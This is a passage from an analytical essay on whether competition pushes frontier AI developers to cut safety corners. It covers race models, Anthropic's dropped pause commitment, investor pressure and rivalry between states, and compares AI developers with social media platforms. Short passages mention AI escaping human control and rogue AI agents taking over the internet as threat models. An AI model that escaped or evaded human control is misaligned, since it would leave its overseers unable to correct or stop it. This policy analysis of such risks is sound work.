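| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this table, the risk rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It falls when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With this information, teams have a reason to gamble if they know they are weak, or to hurry if they are leading and can see a rival close behind.

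Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it when µ is high, which means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 5, enmity at 0.5 and each team aware only of its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams skimp on precautions in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others. When µ is close to 0, no team takes any precautions. Nobody has measured µ for real companies, so the model is useful for suggesting which changes raise or lower the risk, but not for estimating its size.

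It also simplifies a good deal by assuming that there is one finish line, that each team makes one choice, and that no customer, court or regulator punishes carelessness.

### When rivals can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market first, do not race to the bottom on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Their answer was that outside pressure from regulators, lawsuits and customers makes unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them, which keeps the minimum level of safety fairly high.

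They expected those forces to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and developers and regulators also have trouble measuring it. Much of the harm would fall on people other than the developer and its customers. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to worry about a disaster that would cost more.

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that help companies to be careful together:

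- They trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- A company that is careful alone does not lose much by it.
- A company that is careless alone does not gain much by it.
- They all lose badly if everyone is careless.

In the earlier table of two firms' payoffs, the third condition raises the 1 that a firm gets for holding back alone, and the fourth lowers the 4 that its rival gets for pushing ahead. A large enough change to either payoff would change what the firms do. They could cooperate by agreeing on how much testing a model needs and still compete on price and quality.

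Askell and colleagues also doubted that the race to develop AI has a finish line. Companies that come second can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and work under clearer rules. AI development may turn out to be a continuing race to stay ahead. Companies would still hurry, particularly when they were close together, but one that fell behind could catch up later. A three-month delay would then lose a company some sales without threatening its survival.

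Developers also have less reason to ignore safety when they are more likely to be caught. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers who ignore safety may be found out, and then nobody buys their product. Suppose that ignoring safety doubles a company's speed and so gives it two-thirds of the market instead of half. If it has a 25% chance of being found out, its expected share is still half (2/3 × 0.75), so it gains nothing. If there were also a special prize for finishing first, it would take a higher chance of discovery to cancel the gain.

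Newer models contradict the finding that ignorance is safest. Teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can't respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies adjust their pace over time, they all share the risk of a disaster, and they see a rival's progress only when it deploys an AI model. The longer the delay between progress and deployment, the further ahead a company can get before its rivals react, and the more it gains by breaking an agreement to go slowly.

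The payoffs in the earlier table show why, if we treat them as monthly. Over two years, a firm earns 72 by keeping to an agreement (24 × 3). If it breaks the agreement on the first day, it earns 4 a month until its rival notices and 2 a month afterwards, when both are racing. It earns 54 in total if the rival takes three months to notice, so it would do better to keep the agreement, but 78 if the rival takes fifteen months.

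*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities likewise make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In that model, the race can go on forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. The paper also describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who agree with Armstrong about the effect of having more competitors. They find that when more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed.

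Secrecy can therefore help when developers have no way to reach an agreement, but it can do harm when an agreement is possible. Real developers are closer to those in the newer theoretical models, since they release something every few months and watch one another closely. They also keep stronger AI systems in-house, so an agreement among them would probably require outsiders to inspect unreleased systems.

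All these models depend on the assumption that people take more risks under pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with volunteers playing a race game. They chose unsafe development more often when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind, and their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain their choices. The players did not risk losing a company or have to answer to engineers, so this is modest evidence about executives, but it suggests that companies in second and third place may be the most worrying.

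### Shorter tests and weaker promises

Evidence of competitive pressure has to link a developer's reduced care to a rival. Speed alone is not enough, since a monopolist would also want to sell a better model soon.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. It may have chosen that date to respond to a rival, or simply for publicity. The report is therefore good evidence that OpenAI rushed the tests, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason.

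The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newer models for dangers, whereas a tester of GPT-4 recalled having six months. People who knew the process blamed competition, which strengthens the report as evidence of competitive pressure, although they spoke anonymously. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, which may be partly true. The number of days also does not show how many dangers the testers missed.

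OpenAI published similar reasoning that month in a revision of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing models and limiting their release. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

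A sensible argument for the clause is that if anyone can get instructions for a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing to give them. But a second careless model still gives criminals another place to try, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met its own conditions. The clause is clear evidence that OpenAI expected a rival's conduct to affect its own. But it is a plan for the future, and does not on its own show that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard.

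Anthropic changed more. According to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, covered the training of new models as well as their release.

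On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blamed "a collective action problem". It argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if a careful one paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

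It retained a promise to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then delay as needed until the risk was contained or it had lost its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. The promise does not cover the situation most like a race, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. Its first part resembles Armstrong's result for teams that know one another's capabilities, in which a leader takes full precautions only if it is far enough ahead.

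Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. One was that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that it expected to need some safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

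Even a company with no rivals could not have met that standard, but it could have waited until it was able to. Competition explains why Anthropic was unwilling to promise to wait. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

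This is the best evidence of pressure so far, because Anthropic weakened a commitment and named its rivals as a reason. But it did not cancel a pause already under way, and it said the situation it feared lay in the future. A company that simply wanted more freedom would also have reason to blame its competitors.

The change may have made cooperation harder by weakening trust, the first of Askell's five conditions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises from any AI company were worthless. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between early April and late May 2026.

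### What investors add

Frontier models need enormous computing power, and investors pay for much of it before the models earn anything. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI policy, published a list of complaints about Anthropic that included $500 billion of computing deals. If those deals ran for ten years, a term assumed here only for illustration, they would cost about $12.5 billion a quarter, whether or not the company had a new model to sell. Revenue from existing models would cover part of this, but a developer with bills of this size has a strong reason to avoid a pause even if its investors never raise the subject.

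Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. Nolan reports that the company warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that former employees and others close to the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew past 5,000 people. A listing adds to the difficulty because shareholders can sell on the morning a delay is announced.

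The evidence that investors have changed particular decisions is weaker. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a critic's charge that fundraising and competition guide Anthropic more than its formal safety rules do. The charge concerns the company's general direction and doesn't identify a test that investors shortened. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause nine months before the listing. The company's need for money may have caused both, but the dates alone don't establish that.

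### The case for staying at the front

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin that month in a long reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei wrote that the company's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which it would raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He said it could do this far more effectively from the frontier. He listed choices from the past year that had cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

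These steps are good evidence that competition does not determine everything a company does, because a firm that always did the most profitable thing would have skipped some of them. Mowshowitz accepts that they were expensive, though he thinks other considerations compelled the company to take several of them.

There is some evidence that rivals copy good practice. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that US state laws later required similar frameworks. But governments were asking for such policies at the same time. Britain asked the leading developers to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence on its rivals.

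Safety can also be a selling point, at least where customers can see it. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its records, but it has much less reason to do so for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon, since the bank would bear little of the harm. Competition on safety could therefore improve the reliability that buyers notice and do little to protect everyone else, unless the public or regulators punish companies for putting others at risk.

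The claim that a careful firm must stay in front is harder to assess. After a White House meeting in September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that falls far behind does lose influence, and its researchers have to study weaker models. But every developer that considers itself the careful one can use this argument to justify speeding up, which then worries the others.

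A company that is safer than its rival can still increase the overall risk by entering the race. Suppose a careless company, working alone, would build a powerful AI with a 10% risk of disaster. A careful company then enters, and competition makes both hurry, so that the careful company's AI would carry an 8% risk and the careless company's a 15% risk. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk rises to 11.5%. If hurrying had raised the careless company's risk only to 11%, the overall risk would have fallen to 9.5%, and the careful company's entry would have helped. People who argue about Anthropic mostly disagree about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and no one can measure it.

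Developers also argue that delay harms people. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. If he is even partly right, a three-month delay would mean that some people die before a treatment reaches them. On this view, a company with no competitors would also have good reason to hurry, so speed is not a sign that developers are trapped by competition.

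However, a disaster could destroy the same benefits. If they would otherwise last a century, a three-month delay loses 0.25% of them, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing them all by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who is ill today may not accept that calculation, since it gives no special weight to people now alive. The calculation also assumes that the company would learn something during the delay, and Anthropic's experience with laboratory trials suggests that it might not learn much.

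### Rival states

Finally, developers argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will not, and the most powerful technology in the world will belong to a state that Americans trust less than their own companies.

The White House has largely taken this view. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence", covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. At about the same time, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI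 safety*). He shifted his position a little after meeting Xi again in November, saying they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed.

National rivalry raises what Armstrong calls enmity. A government that sees a rival's safe, working AI as almost as bad as a disaster will accept a high risk of disaster to build one first. The argument for racing therefore depends on how bad a rival's success would really be and on how fast the rival is moving.

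*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, explains how racing harms even the winner. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The paper uses a model by Joe Carlsmith that compares the capability a developer has reached with the highest capability it could handle safely. The developer has to hold back whenever the first is about to exceed the second, and a race makes that harder. Racing also gives researchers less time to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and that the winner may be whoever is most willing to abandon safety.

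Rivalry with China also explains less than people sometimes suggest, because it cannot account for the pressure OpenAI and Anthropic put on each other. A rule that bound every American developer equally would remove much of that pressure and leave only the competition between countries. Whether America could adopt such a rule without falling behind would depend on the size of its lead. A country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it for safety, as Anthropic promises to do if it is clearly ahead.

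### "Not a safe AI company"

By the autumn of 2026, some of the sharpest criticism of Anthropic was coming from people who shared its fears. Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. Newport writes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, responded that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. An employee who believes that can reasonably stay if he thinks the work would go on less carefully without him, and Anthropic justifies its own existence with the same argument.

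On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". Tristan Harris signed, as did the Nobel laureate in economics Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

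Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the organisers' main charges, which are that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The second charge is true, since Anthropic announced the change itself. The third is disputed. In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the company had helped to pass California's law at some political risk and had argued for a stronger version.

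The first charge describes a real tension, but a company can fear a technology and hurry to build it without contradicting itself if it believes that someone worse would otherwise build it first. The signatories reject that belief as an excuse for gathering power "in the name of the greater good". They offer no estimate of what would happen if Anthropic stopped, and Anthropic has none that outsiders could check.

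The signatures also don't show broad support for slowing down. One signatory, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The signatories share a distrust of a single firm. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that members of the coalition disagree on almost everything but recognise the danger of a company that convinces itself its own dominance is good for everyone.

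The statement singles out Anthropic, although it acknowledges that rivals are racing too, because Anthropic alone presents itself as a safety company. This could undermine a race to the top on safety. If a developer that promises caution attracts more criticism than one that promises nothing, others may decide to promise less. But a safety promise is worth more if breaking it has consequences, and a public rebuke just before a share sale is one of the few penalties outsiders could impose.

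Later that month an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had set out to create a race to the top, in which it would show that careful development can succeed commercially and other companies would compete on safety. The spokesperson said the company remained true to that vision. This general defence did not change the promise to pause, which under Anthropic's February policy depended on what its competitors do.

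## Testing the comparison premise by premise

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the ground that one careful company cannot slow an industry by stopping alone. This is how critics of social media expected AI developers to reason, since they think the history of the platforms shows where such pressure leads. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Competition for attention led platforms to adopt harmful designs.
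2. AI developers face competitive pressure of the same kind.
3. Good intentions and knowledge of the harm do not remove the pressure.
4. The harm becomes entrenched before anyone corrects it.

Therefore, governments need to adopt binding rules early.

Few critics set the argument out in full. Harris came close in a 2024 article for The Economist, writing that the world had taken a wait-and-see approach to social media, with devastating results, and must not wait even another year with AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more briefly that healthy market competition did not stop addictive recommender systems from spreading and could fail to make advanced AI safe. The first premise supplies the precedent. If it were false, the other three might still be true of AI, but social media would be no reason to believe them.

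### Platforms and their designs

The first premise is correct in that some designs did harm. Heavy users spend hours they later regret, and some teenagers lose sleep. The evidence of damage to whole countries is much weaker.

The premise's claim about the cause is weaker. The evidence from YouTube and Facebook suggests that platforms chose harmful designs mainly because their income rose with use, and they would have had that income even without competitors.

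A defender of the comparison can revise the premise to say that earning money from attention led platforms to adopt harmful designs, and that competition sometimes increased the harm. The evidence supports this version, but it weakens the link to AI, because the second premise is about competition, and the revised premise makes competition only part of the explanation for what went wrong with social media.

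### Pressure on AI developers

People at the companies say the pressure exists. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing the whole frontier at once. They know their employers well, but the statement gives no example of a company changing a decision because of a rival.

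In *The race no one can win*, a 2026 Masters of Scale podcast interview, Aza Raskin says that Google had a chatbot at least as good as ChatGPT and held it back. He says OpenAI then hurried to release ChatGPT because it had heard that Anthropic was thinking of releasing a model, and that Google and the others followed. If this is accurate, it directly supports the premise, since each company acted on what it expected or saw a competitor do. However, Raskin did not witness these decisions, and Google had another reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly might reduce its income from search advertising.

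Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, makes a subtler objection in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She accepts that companies are racing but denies that this shows racing is in their interest. Chess champions might play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for draughts. Her main analogy is of several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Since nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, seeing other cities pull is a poor reason to pull harder.

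Whether the race is real makes no difference to predicting what companies will do, as long as they believe in it. It matters more for deciding how to respond. People use the race to justify exposing others to danger and giving up on agreements with rivals they assume are unstoppable. Both justifications fail if hurrying does not benefit those who hurry. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so believing in a race can help to create one.

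Grace's objection is most convincing about the distant prize of being first to build an AI far more capable than people. It is less convincing about next quarter's sales, because a developer whose model falls six months behind loses customers now, whether or not that future AI would be dangerous.

The second premise therefore holds if "the same kind" means that a company loses if it holds back while its competitors don't. Platforms respond to that threat by taking more of their users' time, and AI developers by spending less time on precautions.

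### Warnings and restraint

Facebook's researchers wrote their warnings for colleagues, and the public read them only after a leak. The heads of AI companies give their warnings in public, which looks like a serious difference from the early platforms.

The clearest case came on 12 September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how, within nine hours, the heads of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace of AI development. That morning, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 3,800-word essay warning that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public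 that year because it had too much safety work to do.

Amodei made one promise that did not depend on anybody else. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. If executives who understand a danger describe it openly and invite evaluators in, the third premise starts to seem too pessimistic.

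David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise everyone would know this was a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that it had done so voluntarily, but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Assessors also do not slow a company down by themselves. A second essay by Amodei includes the speed limit among proposed principles for legislation, according to the review Mowshowitz (2026) published on 2 December, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

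Companies that warn of a danger and carry on give the third premise some support, because they show that knowing about the danger has not been enough to stop them, though not why. Competition may have trapped the executives. They may also only partly believe their own warnings, or find the warnings useful. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose.

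The rules a company supports can help distinguish these explanations. A company caught in a race should welcome a rule that burdens it and its rivals equally, while one that wants an advantage should prefer a rule that mainly burdens smaller competitors. *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system that would let developers verify that rivals around the world had stopped or slowed. OpenAI argued that week that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single company should decide the pace. We would expect either position from a company that feels trapped. But neither company had to give anything up to announce its position, so the announcements are weak evidence until a legislature offers the companies an actual bill.

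Even companies that want to slow down together face a legal problem. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which may have harmed their paying subscribers. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption from that law before working on safety. That is true of OpenAI's own tests, but a shared limit on speed is harder to defend legally. A limit set by a government would largely avoid the problem, which is one of the better arguments for binding rules.

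In August the columnist M. G. Siegler noticed a lull in the release of the most advanced models. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), he compared it to the yellow flag in motor racing, which tells every driver to slow down and forbids overtaking. He acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because AI companies had no formal agreement. Drivers can slow down under a yellow flag without fear of losing ground because they know the others must slow down too.

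### Whether the correction comes too late

Gürsun observes in *Three Lessons from the Social Media Era for the Age of AI* that social networks spread around the world in a few years, while social norms and regulation took more than a decade to respond. She expects the gap to be worse with AI, which schools and companies are adopting faster.

ITIF, a Washington think tank whose donors include large technology companies, has given the most direct reply in *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), which questions whether early rules for social media would have helped. People did not agree on what a better internet would be, since some wanted platforms to remove more content and others less. Where they did agree, they often could not settle the details, and Congress has still not passed a general privacy law. Rules can also do unintended harm, as when a measure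 against online sex trafficking put sex workers in danger. Nobody in 2005 could have described the social media of 2025, and ITIF thinks that forecasts of AI will be no better and that regulating AI too early could do great harm.

This is a good argument against rules that try to decide in advance what a technology should be like. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in 1980. A society can easily change a technology early on, when it does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, change is difficult and expensive.

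But some rules produce the missing knowledge. Legislators could have required YouTube to publish what it knew about teenagers watching after midnight, or guaranteed outside researchers access to data, without first deciding what a good internet would look like. Such a rule would have imposed little burden if the platforms had turned out to be harmless. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* similarly asked for the tools for a slowdown, so that governments could then decide whether to use them.

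One of the premise's supporters has also given evidence against it. Raskin told Masters of Scale that a quarter of the world's population now lives in countries that have barred children from social media or have said they will, and that other countries acted once Australia had shown it was possible. If he is right, the harm could be corrected, although too late for someone who was 13 in 2014.

Whether a company can correct the harm its AI does depends on the harm. It can withdraw a chatbot that flatters people, but once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), it cannot recall them, because anyone may have kept a copy. An AI that escaped human control might leave nobody able to correct anything. The fourth premise is therefore weaker than critics suggest for social media and most AI products, and stronger for a few dangers that have not yet materialised.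 The argument best supports rules about those dangers and rules that make companies disclose what they know.

### The two industries side by side

The premises leave out several differences that affect how a company will respond to pressure.

| | Platforms that live on attention | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | More of people's time, won a few minutes at a time | The best model, and perhaps a lead that others cannot close |
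| Who pays | Mostly advertisers | Mostly subscribers and business customers, with investors paying in advance |
| Who is harmed | Mainly users, and possibly society | Users and outsiders, and in the worst case everyone, including the developer |
| Whether the harm is visible | Slowly, and mixed with other causes | Everyday failures are, but the worst dangers may give little warning |
| Whether it is reversible | Often, though lost years are not | Often, but not after a dangerous model spreads or escapes control |
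| Whether customers reward restraint | A little, when an app annoys them | Yes for reliability, hardly at all for protecting strangers |
| Whether governments push firms on | Seldom; they mostly left platforms alone | Yes in the United States, though it has also asked for safeguards |

Governments make restraint harder for AI developers than they did for platforms. No president urged Facebook to increase the time people spent on it. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, recounts how President Trump, soon after taking office, rescinded an order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies. Six months later the White House published an action plan called "Winning the Race", which called for removing barriers and cutting red tape. Companies have used the same language. Lawfare quotes the leader of a technology trade group who called a proposed ten-year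 ban on state AI rules "important in the race against China".

The row on who is harmed supports the opposite conclusion. A platform's executives can easily tolerate a design that keeps other people's children awake, whereas an AI that nobody can control would threaten the people who built it. How much this difference matters depends on whether AI companies' executives believe that threat is real.

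### Removing the rivals

The two pressures are easier to separate if we imagine changing one condition at a time, starting with a case where each industry has only one company.

An advertising platform would still gain from every extra hour a user spent on it, but it is less clear whether its design would improve. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) presents an economic model of how addictive platforms choose to make their services. In the model, a more addictive service is less worth joining, but people who join want to spend more time on it. Users foresee this when they decide which services to join. Adding a second platform has two opposing effects. Users can go elsewhere, which encourages both platforms to be less addictive. But the platforms also compete for the time of users who join both, and each can take more of it by being more addictive.

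The outcome depends on how much attention the user has to give. The figures below come from applying the model's formulas to the example Ichihashi and Kim plot. The units have no everyday meaning, so only the comparisons matter.

| User's available attention | Addictiveness with one platform | Addictiveness with two | User's benefit with one | User's benefit with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (scarce) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
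| 1.0 (more plentiful) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

When attention is scarce, a single platform already gets all the time the user has, so it gains nothing by making its service more addictive at the expense of quality. Two platforms compete for that time, and both become more addictive. When attention is more plentiful, a single platform makes its service more addictive until it is barely worth joining. A competitor then protects the user, who can leave one service and still enjoy the other. Removing rivals from social media could therefore help or harm users, but the remaining platform would still have an incentive to take more of their time while they had any left.

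For an AI developer, the change would be much greater. Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion a month for a year, and the company is considering three more months of tests. Without a rival, it would earn the same $24 billion three months later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the delay would cost it about $0.6 billion. If a rival released a similar model during those three months and took half the customers for the year, the delay would cost about $12 billion, twenty times as much. These numbers are invented, but waiting costs much more whenever customers move to whichever company releases first.

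A lone developer would still have some reasons to hurry. It would have computing bills to pay, and it might sincerely want to bring forward a medical discovery. If only its American rivals disappeared, it would also still worry about China. A single developer is not an attractive solution either. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about a race between states to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), warns that the few people in control of such a system would hold a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.

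### Replacing advertising with subscriptions

If every company had to rely on subscriptions instead, Ichihashi and Kim's model implies that a platform charging a fixed price would set addictiveness at zero, because extra hours would bring it no extra money. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) presents another model, in which users are worse off under advertising than under subscriptions. Some users trust advertisements too much and buy products they would not otherwise want, which raises prices for the others.

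*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) complicates this with an experiment on 1,810 American Facebook users, some of whom were given software that hid most advertisements. Those users saw 82% fewer advertisements but spent only 6% more time on Facebook, so advertisements seem to bother people very little. People object far more to paying money. The researchers then simulated a Facebook funded entirely by subscriptions and found that advertising earned the company about as much and left users better off overall than subscriptions did.

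That result counts against the idea that users would be happier if they paid. But the simulation assumes that the content stays the same, so it doesn't test the critics' main objection to advertising, which is that it gives the platform a reason to choose worse content.

Without a rule against advertising, a platform that starts with subscriptions may also turn to advertising later. Proserpio and Wilbur collect cases of founders who changed their minds about it. Google's founders wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers. In 2009 Jeff Bezos called advertising the price of an unremarkable product, and by 2024 Amazon was earning $56 billion a year from it. The head of Netflix ruled out advertisements in 2015, and the company later introduced them.

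A fixed subscription weakens the incentive to maximise hours, although a company that fears cancellations keeps some of it. It does not reduce the pressure to race other AI developers, because a customer who pays $20 a month for the best model will switch when another company has a better one. Anthropic already depended on selling access to its models when it named its rivals as a reason for dropping its promise.

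### Telling every firm the full harm

Finally, even if every company learned exactly how much harm its products would do, platforms would change less than one might hope. YouTube knew that some teenagers watched after midnight, and Facebook knew that arguments attracted clicks. The harm fell on other people, so knowing more about it did not cost the companies money. Companies would have a stronger reason to change if the public learned the same facts, because parents could then take the phone away and juries could award damages.

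AI developers might respond differently, because they could be among the victims of a disaster. Suppose two equally matched companies are competing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and each company loses D in a disaster.

- If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5.
- If one races alone, it wins, with a 15% risk of disaster. It scores 0.85 − 0.15D, and the other company scores −0.15D.
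- If both race, they cut more corners and the risk rises to 25%. Each scores 0.375 − 0.25D.

| Cost of a disaster, D (all numbers invented) | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause 0.50, race 0.70 | Pause −0.15, race 0.13 | Race whatever the rival does |
| 3 | Pause 0.50, race 0.40 | Pause −0.45, race −0.38 | Do what the rival does |
| 5 | Pause 0.50, race 0.10 | Pause −0.75, race −0.88 | Pause whatever the rival does |

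When D is below about 2.3, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and information helps only if it changes how the companies value a disaster. Between 2.3 and 3.75, each company would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Above 3.75, each would pause even if the other raced, because racing too would add too much to the danger they share. Raskin described the same shift when he said that "the fear of all of us losing" has to exceed each party's fear of losing to the other.

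Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar progression in a more detailed model of two states. Their model also allows one state to be ahead, which produces a fourth outcome in which the leader pauses out of caution because it expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees its chance and races. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race between states to build superintelligence belongs in the middle case, where trust decides the outcome. It reasons that anything powerful enough to be worth such a race could also ruin the winner.

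Companies differ from states in ways that lower D. Unless a disaster causes human extinction, a company can lose only what it owns, and its managers may have sold their shares before it happens. People may also respond to danger less predictably than the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a race game in which the data did not support the predicted difference between two levels of risk.

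The larger problem is that nobody can tell the companies the full extent of the harm. One executive may put the risk at 1% and another at 20%, and no experiment can settle the disagreement before they have to choose. The one who thinks the risk is low will race, and the other then has to decide whether to follow. If better evidence persuaded all AI developers, it could therefore slow them, even though it did not slow platforms.

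### One precedent or several

Harris and Raskin treat social media as proof that incentives predict results. Raskin said that nearly everything they had predicted since 2013 had come true, and estimated a 95% or greater chance that a new technology disappoints in this way.

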